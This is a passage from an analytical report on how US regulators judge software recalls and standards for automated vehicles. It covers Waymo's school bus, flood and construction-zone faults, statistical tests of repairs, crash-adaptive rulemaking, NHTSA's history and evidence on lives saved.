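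The count of 20 crashes has the same weakness as the school bus total. Without the number of miles people drove with the updated system, nobody can tell whether crashes became less common. It would be better to compare how long drivers look away from the road under the old and new warnings. Investigators would need to test volunteers on a track or in a simulator, or use camera records from ordinary driving. They couldn't replay old recordings, because a driver in a recording can't respond to a new warning.

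### How to judge a software repair

An investigator should first define failure by the vehicle's behaviour, as NHTSA's information request about school buses does. The definition should count it as a failure when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, even if remote staff told it to go, as happened on January 12.

The next task is to count encounters as well as failures. The company's logs are the obvious source, but a car that doesn't recognise a school bus may not log an encounter. Cameras on the buses provide a check. If the cameras in one city record 20 failures and the company's logs show 30, with 15 in both, the logs include three-quarters of the failures the cameras caught. If the logs are equally complete for the failures the cameras missed, the real total is about 40 (30 ÷ 0.75).

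By the rule of three, it again takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Each failure raises the number needed.

| Failures since the update | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

A large fleet can reach these totals quickly. If each of 3,000 robotaxis met a stopped school bus once every ten school days, the fleet would have 300 encounters a day and reach 3,000 in two school weeks. On that assumption, Waymo could have had a first answer at about the time it filed the recall, 11 months before NHTSA opened its query.

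Still, 1 in 1,000 is a modest target, because a fleet that failed that often would pass 54 stopped buses in a 180-day school year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters without a failure, or more than five school years at the same pace. Road data can therefore reveal a bad repair within weeks, but the company needs simulation and an understanding of the cause to show that a repair has made failures that rare.

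The calculation also assumes that encounters are independent, and the freeway incidents suggest that they often aren't. Waymo's 13 spring incidents happened on only three days. If seven cars drive through the same gap in a row of cones, the company has learned about one confusing site. Similarly, 3,000 clean passes of one well-marked closure would show little about other closures. Investigators should count distinct sites rather than encounters, and the company should be able to close a road to the rest of its fleet as soon as the first car makes a mistake there.

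Comparing the old and new software on the same recorded encounters gives evidence much faster. Testers have to run the old version first, because if the faulty software behaves perfectly in the simulation, the simulation can't show that the new software is better. The table gives invented results for 1,000 encounters.

| | New version stays stopped | New version passes the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Old version stays stopped | 965 | 5 |
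| Old version passes the bus | 27 | 3 |

The update reduces the failures from 30 to 8. The two versions behave differently in 32 encounters, and the new one does better in 27 of them. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the new one would be about one in 18,000. But the three failures that remain and the five new ones each need an explanation. NHTSA should also choose some of the encounters itself and keep them secret from the engineers, who could otherwise adjust the software until it passed those cases.

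A company can make a similar comparison on the road while it sends out the update. Waymo took 12 days to update its fleet in November 2025, so cars with the old and new versions were driving during the same school term. Suppose the cars running each version had encountered 2,000 stopped buses, and the old version had failed eight times and the new one never. If both versions were equally likely to fail, the chance that all eight failures would involve the old one is one in 256. The comparison would be fairest if the company chose at random which cars to update first.

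Finally, investigators have to look for new faults, especially the opposite of the one the company repaired. Waymo's cars had moved off because of features meant to stop them blocking buses, so its engineers should check that a car waiting for a school bus still makes room for an ambulance. The freeway update slows a car that might be in a construction zone. If the software detects construction zones where there are none, the car will slow down in fast traffic and may be hit from behind.

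### Whether a trade-off profile would have exposed the faults

These recalls are a fair test of the trade-off profile described earlier, which is one possible form of the tools Cooper and colleagues want.

| Recall | What went wrong | Would the profile have exposed it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | The car stopped, then decided to move off | No |
| Flooded roads (26E026) | The car detected the water, slowed and drove in | No |
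| Construction zones (26E035) | The car did not recognise the zone, or gave other hazards priority | Perhaps, where recognition failed |
| Autopilot (23V838) | Drivers stopped paying attention | Only if the tests included ordinary drivers |

Slow reactions did not cause the school bus fault. Waymo's software would have had excellent figures for reaction time and detection and still driven past the bus. A much simpler test would have been more useful, in which a robotaxi stops for a school bus while other vehicles wait nearby and has to stay put until the bus retracts its stop arm. Since the fault arrived with one release, running that test on each new version might well have caught it before any child was at risk.

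In the January 12 incident, the remote agent faced the choice between speed and accuracy. A robotaxi that has already stopped for a possible school bus loses very little by waiting, so the agent could have taken longer to look, or a second person could have checked the answer. The profile has no entry for remote staff. It should include their error rate as well as their response time, because measuring only response time will encourage mistakes.

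In San Antonio, too, the robotaxi detected the danger in time to slow down. Its software had to choose between stopping for water that might be shallow and entering water that might be deep. This resembles the choice between stopping needlessly and stopping late, but more time would not necessarily have helped. The profile also covers only pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. A regulator could add flooded lanes, but it would have had to anticipate that hazard for the profile to cover this case.

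The profile is more likely to reveal failures in construction zones. At 65 mph, a car that recognises a row of cones from 100 metres away reaches them in less than three and a half seconds. If the profile recorded how far away the software recognises cones and closure signs, it could show that the cars had too little time to change lanes safely. It would not reveal cases where the software recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid something else.

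Autopilot is the clearest example of why tests should measure the reaction time of the driver and the car together. Many drivers in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed had time to brake but did so too late or not at all, so tests of the software alone would have missed the problem. Testing volunteers after an hour of using Autopilot would probably have shown some very slow reactions, and a regulator could then have asked for stronger checks on drivers before Tesla sold two million cars.

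So the profile, as proposed here, would not clearly have exposed any of the three Waymo faults. Four recalls are a small sample, and they may under-represent timing faults, which are harder to notice than the illegal driving a school bus camera records. A car that brakes half a second late usually still stops in time, so the delay goes unnoticed until a pedestrian steps out closer to the car.

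## Turning crash findings into standards and judging the results

A recall binds only the manufacturer that files it. When one company repairs software that drives around stopped school buses, a rival whose cars would do the same has no duty to change them until someone finds the fault in those cars too. To require every manufacturer to prevent the fault, NHTSA has to write a standard.

### From one fleet to every fleet

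The NTSB can recommend a standard after investigating a crash. The Transportation Secretary must reply to the recommendation but may decline it. In a February 2021 letter that Fodouop cites, the NTSB criticised NHTSA for letting manufacturers define safety for themselves and urged it to set specific requirements.

Anyone can also petition NHTSA to write a standard or to decide that a vehicle has a defect. The agency has 120 days to answer a defect petition, but it sometimes takes far longer. The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that NHTSA took 331 days to grant one petition from 2018 and 695 days to deny another. Staff said some denials ran late because managers wanted more time to word them tactfully.

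If NHTSA agrees to act, it has to turn the findings from one crash into a requirement that makes sense for every vehicle. For example, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, a narrow rule might require cars to detect a person underneath them. A broader one might require a car to stay still after any collision until someone has confirmed that nobody is under or against it. The broader rule would work for cars with different sensors, and testers could check compliance with a dummy. It would need an exception for places where staying put is more dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

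### Crash-adaptive regulation

Fodouop wants NHTSA to revise its standards continually as automated cars crash, a model the 2023 article calls crash-adaptive regulation. It would work like this:

1. Before deployment, NHTSA tells manufacturers what data their cars must record.
2. After a crash, the manufacturer hands over the data needed to reconstruct it, perhaps only for the last minute.
3. NHTSA replays the crash in its own simulator and judges whether the car kept the risk reasonable throughout.
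4. It looks for changes that would have avoided the crash, such as braking a second earlier.
5. It estimates what each possible requirement would cost and save nationally, and chooses the best.
6. Every manufacturer updates its software to comply, and NHTSA can order a recall if one does not.

Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian whose grey clothes match the road. Fodouop imagines a new rule requiring every automated car to detect such a person from 100 feet away. A car travelling at 40 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 75 feet to stop, which leaves 0.4 seconds to react. At 50 mph it needs 117 feet, so it could obey the rule and still hit the person. Fodouop recognises that a real standard would have to link the distance to speed. It would be simpler to require the car to stop in time, as the automatic braking standard does, and test it with a dummy in grey clothes.

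The scheme is attractive because each manufacturer would learn from its competitors' crashes as well as its own. NHTSA already has the legal power to demand the data and reconstruct the crash. But the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, normally requires the agency to publish a proposal and consider public comments before changing a standard. Fodouop accepts that faster changes would require more money and a partial exemption from the Act, which Congress would have to grant, and leaves the design of the new procedure to others.

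Ordinary rulemaking is too slow for this purpose. NHTSA took just over three years to go from proposal to final rule on stability control for heavy vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. Eno contrasts this with a driver training rule that another agency first negotiated with the industry, labour unions and safety groups. The negotiations took about four months, and the rule then went from proposal to final rule in nine months.

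But commenters can catch mistakes. Manufacturers' objections to the automatic braking standard led NHTSA to add $72 million a year to its cost estimate. A hasty standard can even cause crashes. In *Paccar v. NHTSA* (1978), a federal appeals court rejected a requirement that trucks stop in shorter distances because meeting it depended on antilock brakes that were not yet reliable, which made some accidents more likely. Congress could keep full rulemaking for the test methods and pass marks, and let NHTSA add new test scenarios after a short comment period. Manufacturers could still point out flaws in a scenario without delaying it for years.

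NHTSA might also write rules that fit past crashes too closely, a problem statisticians call overfitting. If it had records of 20 crashes with cyclists at dusk, it could guard against this by drafting a requirement from 12 and testing it on the other eight. A requirement that would have prevented 11 of the 12 but only two of the eight probably reflects details peculiar to those 12. NHTSA would also have to check that the requirement doesn't cause needless braking on ordinary trips.

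Fodouop suggests that NHTSA could hire a private company to supply the simulator, provided the agency understands how it works. A fairly simple simulator would let NHTSA calculate for itself whether braking a second earlier would have avoided a crash. But to find out whether the car's software could have braked a second earlier, NHTSA would have to run that software, which would require the manufacturer's help. The NTSB had to rely on Uber in the same way after the Tempe crash. NHTSA could at least require a simulator to reproduce the real crash, and some track tests its makers had not seen, before trusting its predictions.

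Fodouop also warns that the industry may settle on designs whose decisions nobody can explain. Driving models that plan a path directly from camera images have made this more likely since 2023. An agency can still test what such a car does, so a requirement about results would suit these designs better than one about how the software detects or classifies objects.

### Why NHTSA moved from rules to recalls

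NHTSA's history suggests that Congress and the courts might not let it revise standards so freely. Congress created the agency mainly to write standards that would force carmakers to develop safer technology, and until 1974 it did mostly that. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing rules and was recalling vehicles instead. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) explains this shift as an adaptation to a legal culture that distrusts general rules made in advance but accepts penalties and repairs afterwards.

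Manufacturers could challenge a rule in court before it took effect, and they won damaging victories, including the Chrysler and Paccar cases. Judges were much more receptive to recalls, probably in part because a rule depends on a forecast about millions of future cars, while a recall case usually begins with parts that have already broken.

Politics had the same effect. Many drivers resented being made to wear seat belts, and the Reagan administration wanted to reduce regulation of industry. Between about 1986 and 2002, a period Mashaw and Harfst call the "Ice Age of Rulemaking", White House reviews delayed proposals and some of NHTSA's leaders had little enthusiasm for its mission. John Dingell, who controlled the responsible House committee, blocked attempts to revive the agency. Cost also mattered, because NHTSA has to estimate the nationwide costs and benefits of a major rule but not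 of a recall.

Congress later ordered NHTSA to write more rules, but most of those it wrote required technology that carmakers were already fitting to many new cars, so the industry had little reason to sue. Mashaw and Harfst suspect that the agency's caution led to avoidable deaths, particularly through the long delay in requiring airbags. They also conclude that recalls have "no demonstrable systemic effect" on vehicle safety, although in some years recalls have covered more vehicles than Americans bought new.

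The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed this history at a Senate hearing in 2013, saying the evidence did not support claims that rulemaking had slowed and recalls had surged. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules is a poor measure of how strict they are. The automatic braking standard supports their point. It required more than most cars could do, carmakers challenged it in court, and NHTSA now wants to delay it.

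A recall, however, deals with a fault that has already appeared, in the vehicles that have it, so NHTSA does not have to predict the fault years ahead. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) defends the existing American system as an example of regulation that can keep up with changing technology. Waymo finished its first school bus repair eight weeks after the first known failure, whereas a standard for the same behaviour would have taken years.

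The older evidence on recalls may also be a poor guide to automated cars. Most recalls have concerned parts such as brakes and airbags. Supporters of automation often attribute 94% of road deaths to human error, and even if that figure is too high, repairing parts could never have prevented most crashes. In a robotaxi, software does the driving, so a recall can correct how the car drives.

### Lives saved by vehicle technology

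The best evidence on standards is Kahane's 2015 report for NHTSA, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. Kahane estimates that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

Kahane worked backwards from actual deaths to estimate how many people would have died without the safety technologies. Suppose 381 drivers died in frontal crashes while wearing seat belts, in cars with airbags and steering columns designed to absorb energy. Earlier comparisons of cars built just before and just after a change had shown that airbags cut such deaths by 25.3%, belts by 42% and the steering columns by 12.1%. If a technology prevents a share e of deaths, the number without it is the actual number divided by (1 − e).

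| Technology removed | Deaths without it | Lives it saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 381 | – |
| Airbags | 510 | 129 |
| Seat belts | 879 | 369 |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 1,000 | 121 |

The three technologies together therefore saved 619 of 1,000 drivers. Kahane repeated this calculation for every fatal crash in the national records, allowing for the type of crash and the equipment in each car. Kahane acknowledges that the total is hypothetical, because if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which would have saved some of the same people.

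Occupant deaths per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction in risk to vehicle technology and a 57% reduction to everything else, including better roads, better medicine and changes in who drives. The remaining risks multiply (0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19), giving the 81% total. The largest jump in lives saved, from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, came when states began to require people to wear seat belts. Most of the increase was from belts that a standard had put in cars years earlier, but which achieved much less until the law required people to wear them.

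These figures include lives saved by equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily or before they had to, so they don't measure the effect of the standards alone. Voluntary improvements continued after the first standards took effect in 1968, so the small number of lives saved before then, about 1,800, doesn't show that the standards deserve nearly all the credit. Carmakers had generally improved their door locks before a federal standard required it, and they redesigned instrument panels in ways that no standard specifically required. Door locks and interior protection together account for about 77,000 of the lives saved, an eighth of the total, and only part of that is due to regulation. Side curtains that inflate in a rollover had saved an estimated 178 people by 2012, all of them before the relevant standard began to apply.

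Kahane gives no overall split, and any split would depend on how quickly carmakers would have adopted each technology without a standard. For example, suppose a feature saves 1,000 lives over the lifetime of each year's new cars if all of them have it, and a standard requires it from now on.

| Share of new cars with the feature if there were no standard, years 1 to 5 | Lives the feature saves with the standard | Lives saved because of the standard |
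|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 100% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% | 5,000 | 4,000 |

A count of lives saved by the technology would be the same in both rows, but the standard in the second row achieves four times as much. This is the strongest reason to take Mashaw and Harfst's criticism seriously, because an agency that requires only what most new cars already have can report many lives saved while changing little.

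### What recalls achieve

There is less evidence about recalls. *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?* (2011) combined individual drivers' accident records with recall data for their vehicle models to follow groups of similar drivers over time. A 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by between 0.78% and 1.6%. The effect was stronger for recalls classed as hazardous and for accidents that injured people, and much weaker for accidents that only damaged property.

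We would expect that pattern if repairs prevent serious failures, so it is evidence against the view that recalls do nothing. But models were not recalled at random, and news of a recall may also make owners drive more carefully or have other faults repaired during the same visit. Even if the result is correct, the effect on national totals, which Mashaw and Harfst had in mind, could be small.

A recall prevents injuries only if the cars are repaired. Models with higher repair rates had fewer accidents in the following years, according to the same study. American owners have typically had roughly 70% of recalled cars repaired. At that rate, a defect that would injure 100 people a year would still injure about 30, even if the repair always worked. Reminders can help. *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) estimates that an online advertising campaign by NHTSA led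 to 20,712 more repairs per recall over a year, not counting airbag recalls, where the effect was larger. For robotaxis, remote updates almost eliminate the problem of unrepaired vehicles.

Recalls are also expensive. The Cato Institute's *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* put carmakers' spending at well over $12 billion a year, although that includes warranty work unrelated to safety. Software updates cost far less, so cost is a weaker objection to recalling driving software.

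### The GM ignition switch

A fault cannot be repaired quickly if nobody recognises it. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of position when a heavy key ring or the driver's knee jolted it. The engine then cut out and the airbags lost power, often moments before a crash. GM strengthened the part in 2006 but kept the old part number, which made the change very hard for outsiders to notice. It did not recall the cars until 2014.

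NHTSA also missed chances to act. In 2007 a police report linked the switch to airbags that had not inflated, and some of the agency's staff proposed an investigation that year, but NHTSA decided against it. The 124 known deaths were spread over about ten years, or roughly one a month in a country where well over 2,000 people die on the roads each month. Crash totals could not have revealed the fault, and finding it required someone who understood that a loose switch could disable an airbag.

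The records that automated cars keep should make such faults easier to find. But a company could still repair a fault through an unannounced software update, which would hide it as effectively as the unchanged part number did. NHTSA could require companies to keep a log of every update that changes how the car drives, with the reason for it, and could inspect the log whenever similar incidents appear.

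Companies that conceal safety information should also face larger penalties than NHTSA can impose. DOT OIG investigators took part in the criminal case in which Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for hiding defects. That is more than eight times the current maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations, and 800 times what Cruise paid NHTSA for its incomplete crash reports.

### Audits and staffing

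After the GM case, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx asked the inspector general to examine how NHTSA collected and analysed safety data (Grigorian and Englund, *DOT Issues Scathing Internal Report of NHTSA's Defect Investigation Processes*). According to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015), the audit found weak data analysis, too few staff, inadequate training and too little use of the agency's authority over manufacturers.

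NHTSA then reorganised its defects office and increased the staff of its main divisions from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021. Yet DOT OIG reported in 2023 that the number of investigations had hardly changed. The office opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations and five engineering analyses a year from 2015 to 2017, and 17 and four from 2018 to 2021. The new staff may still have had an effect, because many manufacturers agree to a recall before a formal investigation begins. Other weaknesses the auditors found are harder to excuse. The scores staff are supposed to use to rank problems by urgency were missing from 41% of records, including some about fires and fuel leaks, and information was scattered across several computer systems.

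Investigations into completed recalls had been open for an average of 488 days, against a target of 120. At that pace, the query into Waymo's school bus repair would last until March 2028.

NHTSA lost 30% of its staff between 2024 and January 2026. The administration asked for 6.8% less money for 2026, and Congress provided $23 million less than requested, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The agency had completed 38 of the 57 rules that Congress ordered in three transport laws passed since 2012. It also plans to write tests of behavioural competencies for automated cars before January 2029.

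Crash-adaptive regulation would require NHTSA to hire specialists to run a simulator and to keep writing new rules, on top of this workload. Fodouop notes that the FDA and other agencies have hired people with the necessary skills. NHTSA could start with a small team that replays only the most serious crashes, but it could not run the whole scheme with its present staff.

### Measures for judging the mix

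DOT OIG notes that the defects office judges its success partly by how many vehicles manufacturers recall each year. This is a poor measure, because the number rises when manufacturers build worse cars and falls when a good standard prevents faults. Three other measures would be more useful.

| Measure | How to count it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first incident to effective repair | From the earliest incident in any record until evidence shows that failures are rarer than an agreed limit | A good average can hide a few very slow cases |
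| Repeat incidents after repair | The same dangerous behaviour, whatever its cause, per encounter | The count may rise because detection has improved |
| Share of recalled faults later covered by a standard | Faults for which a binding test exists within, say, five years | It rewards narrow rules about rare faults |

The first measure matters because a defect injures more people the longer a repair takes. Suppose a defect injures one person every 10 million miles in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. If an effective repair takes eight weeks, the defect will injure one or two people. If it takes 617 days, the average age of the older preliminary evaluations in the 2023 audit, the defect will injure about 18.

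A fault's duration has to be measured from the earliest incident that anyone recorded, because otherwise a company could improve its figure by being slow to recognise the fault. By this measure, Waymo's school bus fault had lasted more than 14 months by December 2026, rather than eight weeks.

The third measure would show whether NHTSA is learning from recalls. Waymo's recalls since 2025 have involved chains and gates, school buses, floods, construction zones and police directing traffic, and no federal standard yet tests how an automated car handles any of them. NHTSA should not aim for 100%, since some faults come from one company's unusual design and need no general rule. It would be sensible to start with school buses and construction zones, which are on almost every fleet's routes.

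NHTSA should also evaluate individual repairs and standards as carefully as it has evaluated equipment. Between 1975 and 2014, it published 82 studies of particular standards and technologies, many of which compared vehicles built just before a change with those built just after. This method suits driving software well because an update creates a clear before and after within weeks, for the same cars on the same streets.

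A regulator that relied only on these measures would have an incentive to be too strict, because they leave out people who are hurt before a safer car is approved. When a new requirement delays a release, NHTSA could publish an estimate of the injuries the delay will cause, then correct it after the cars have been on the road for a year.
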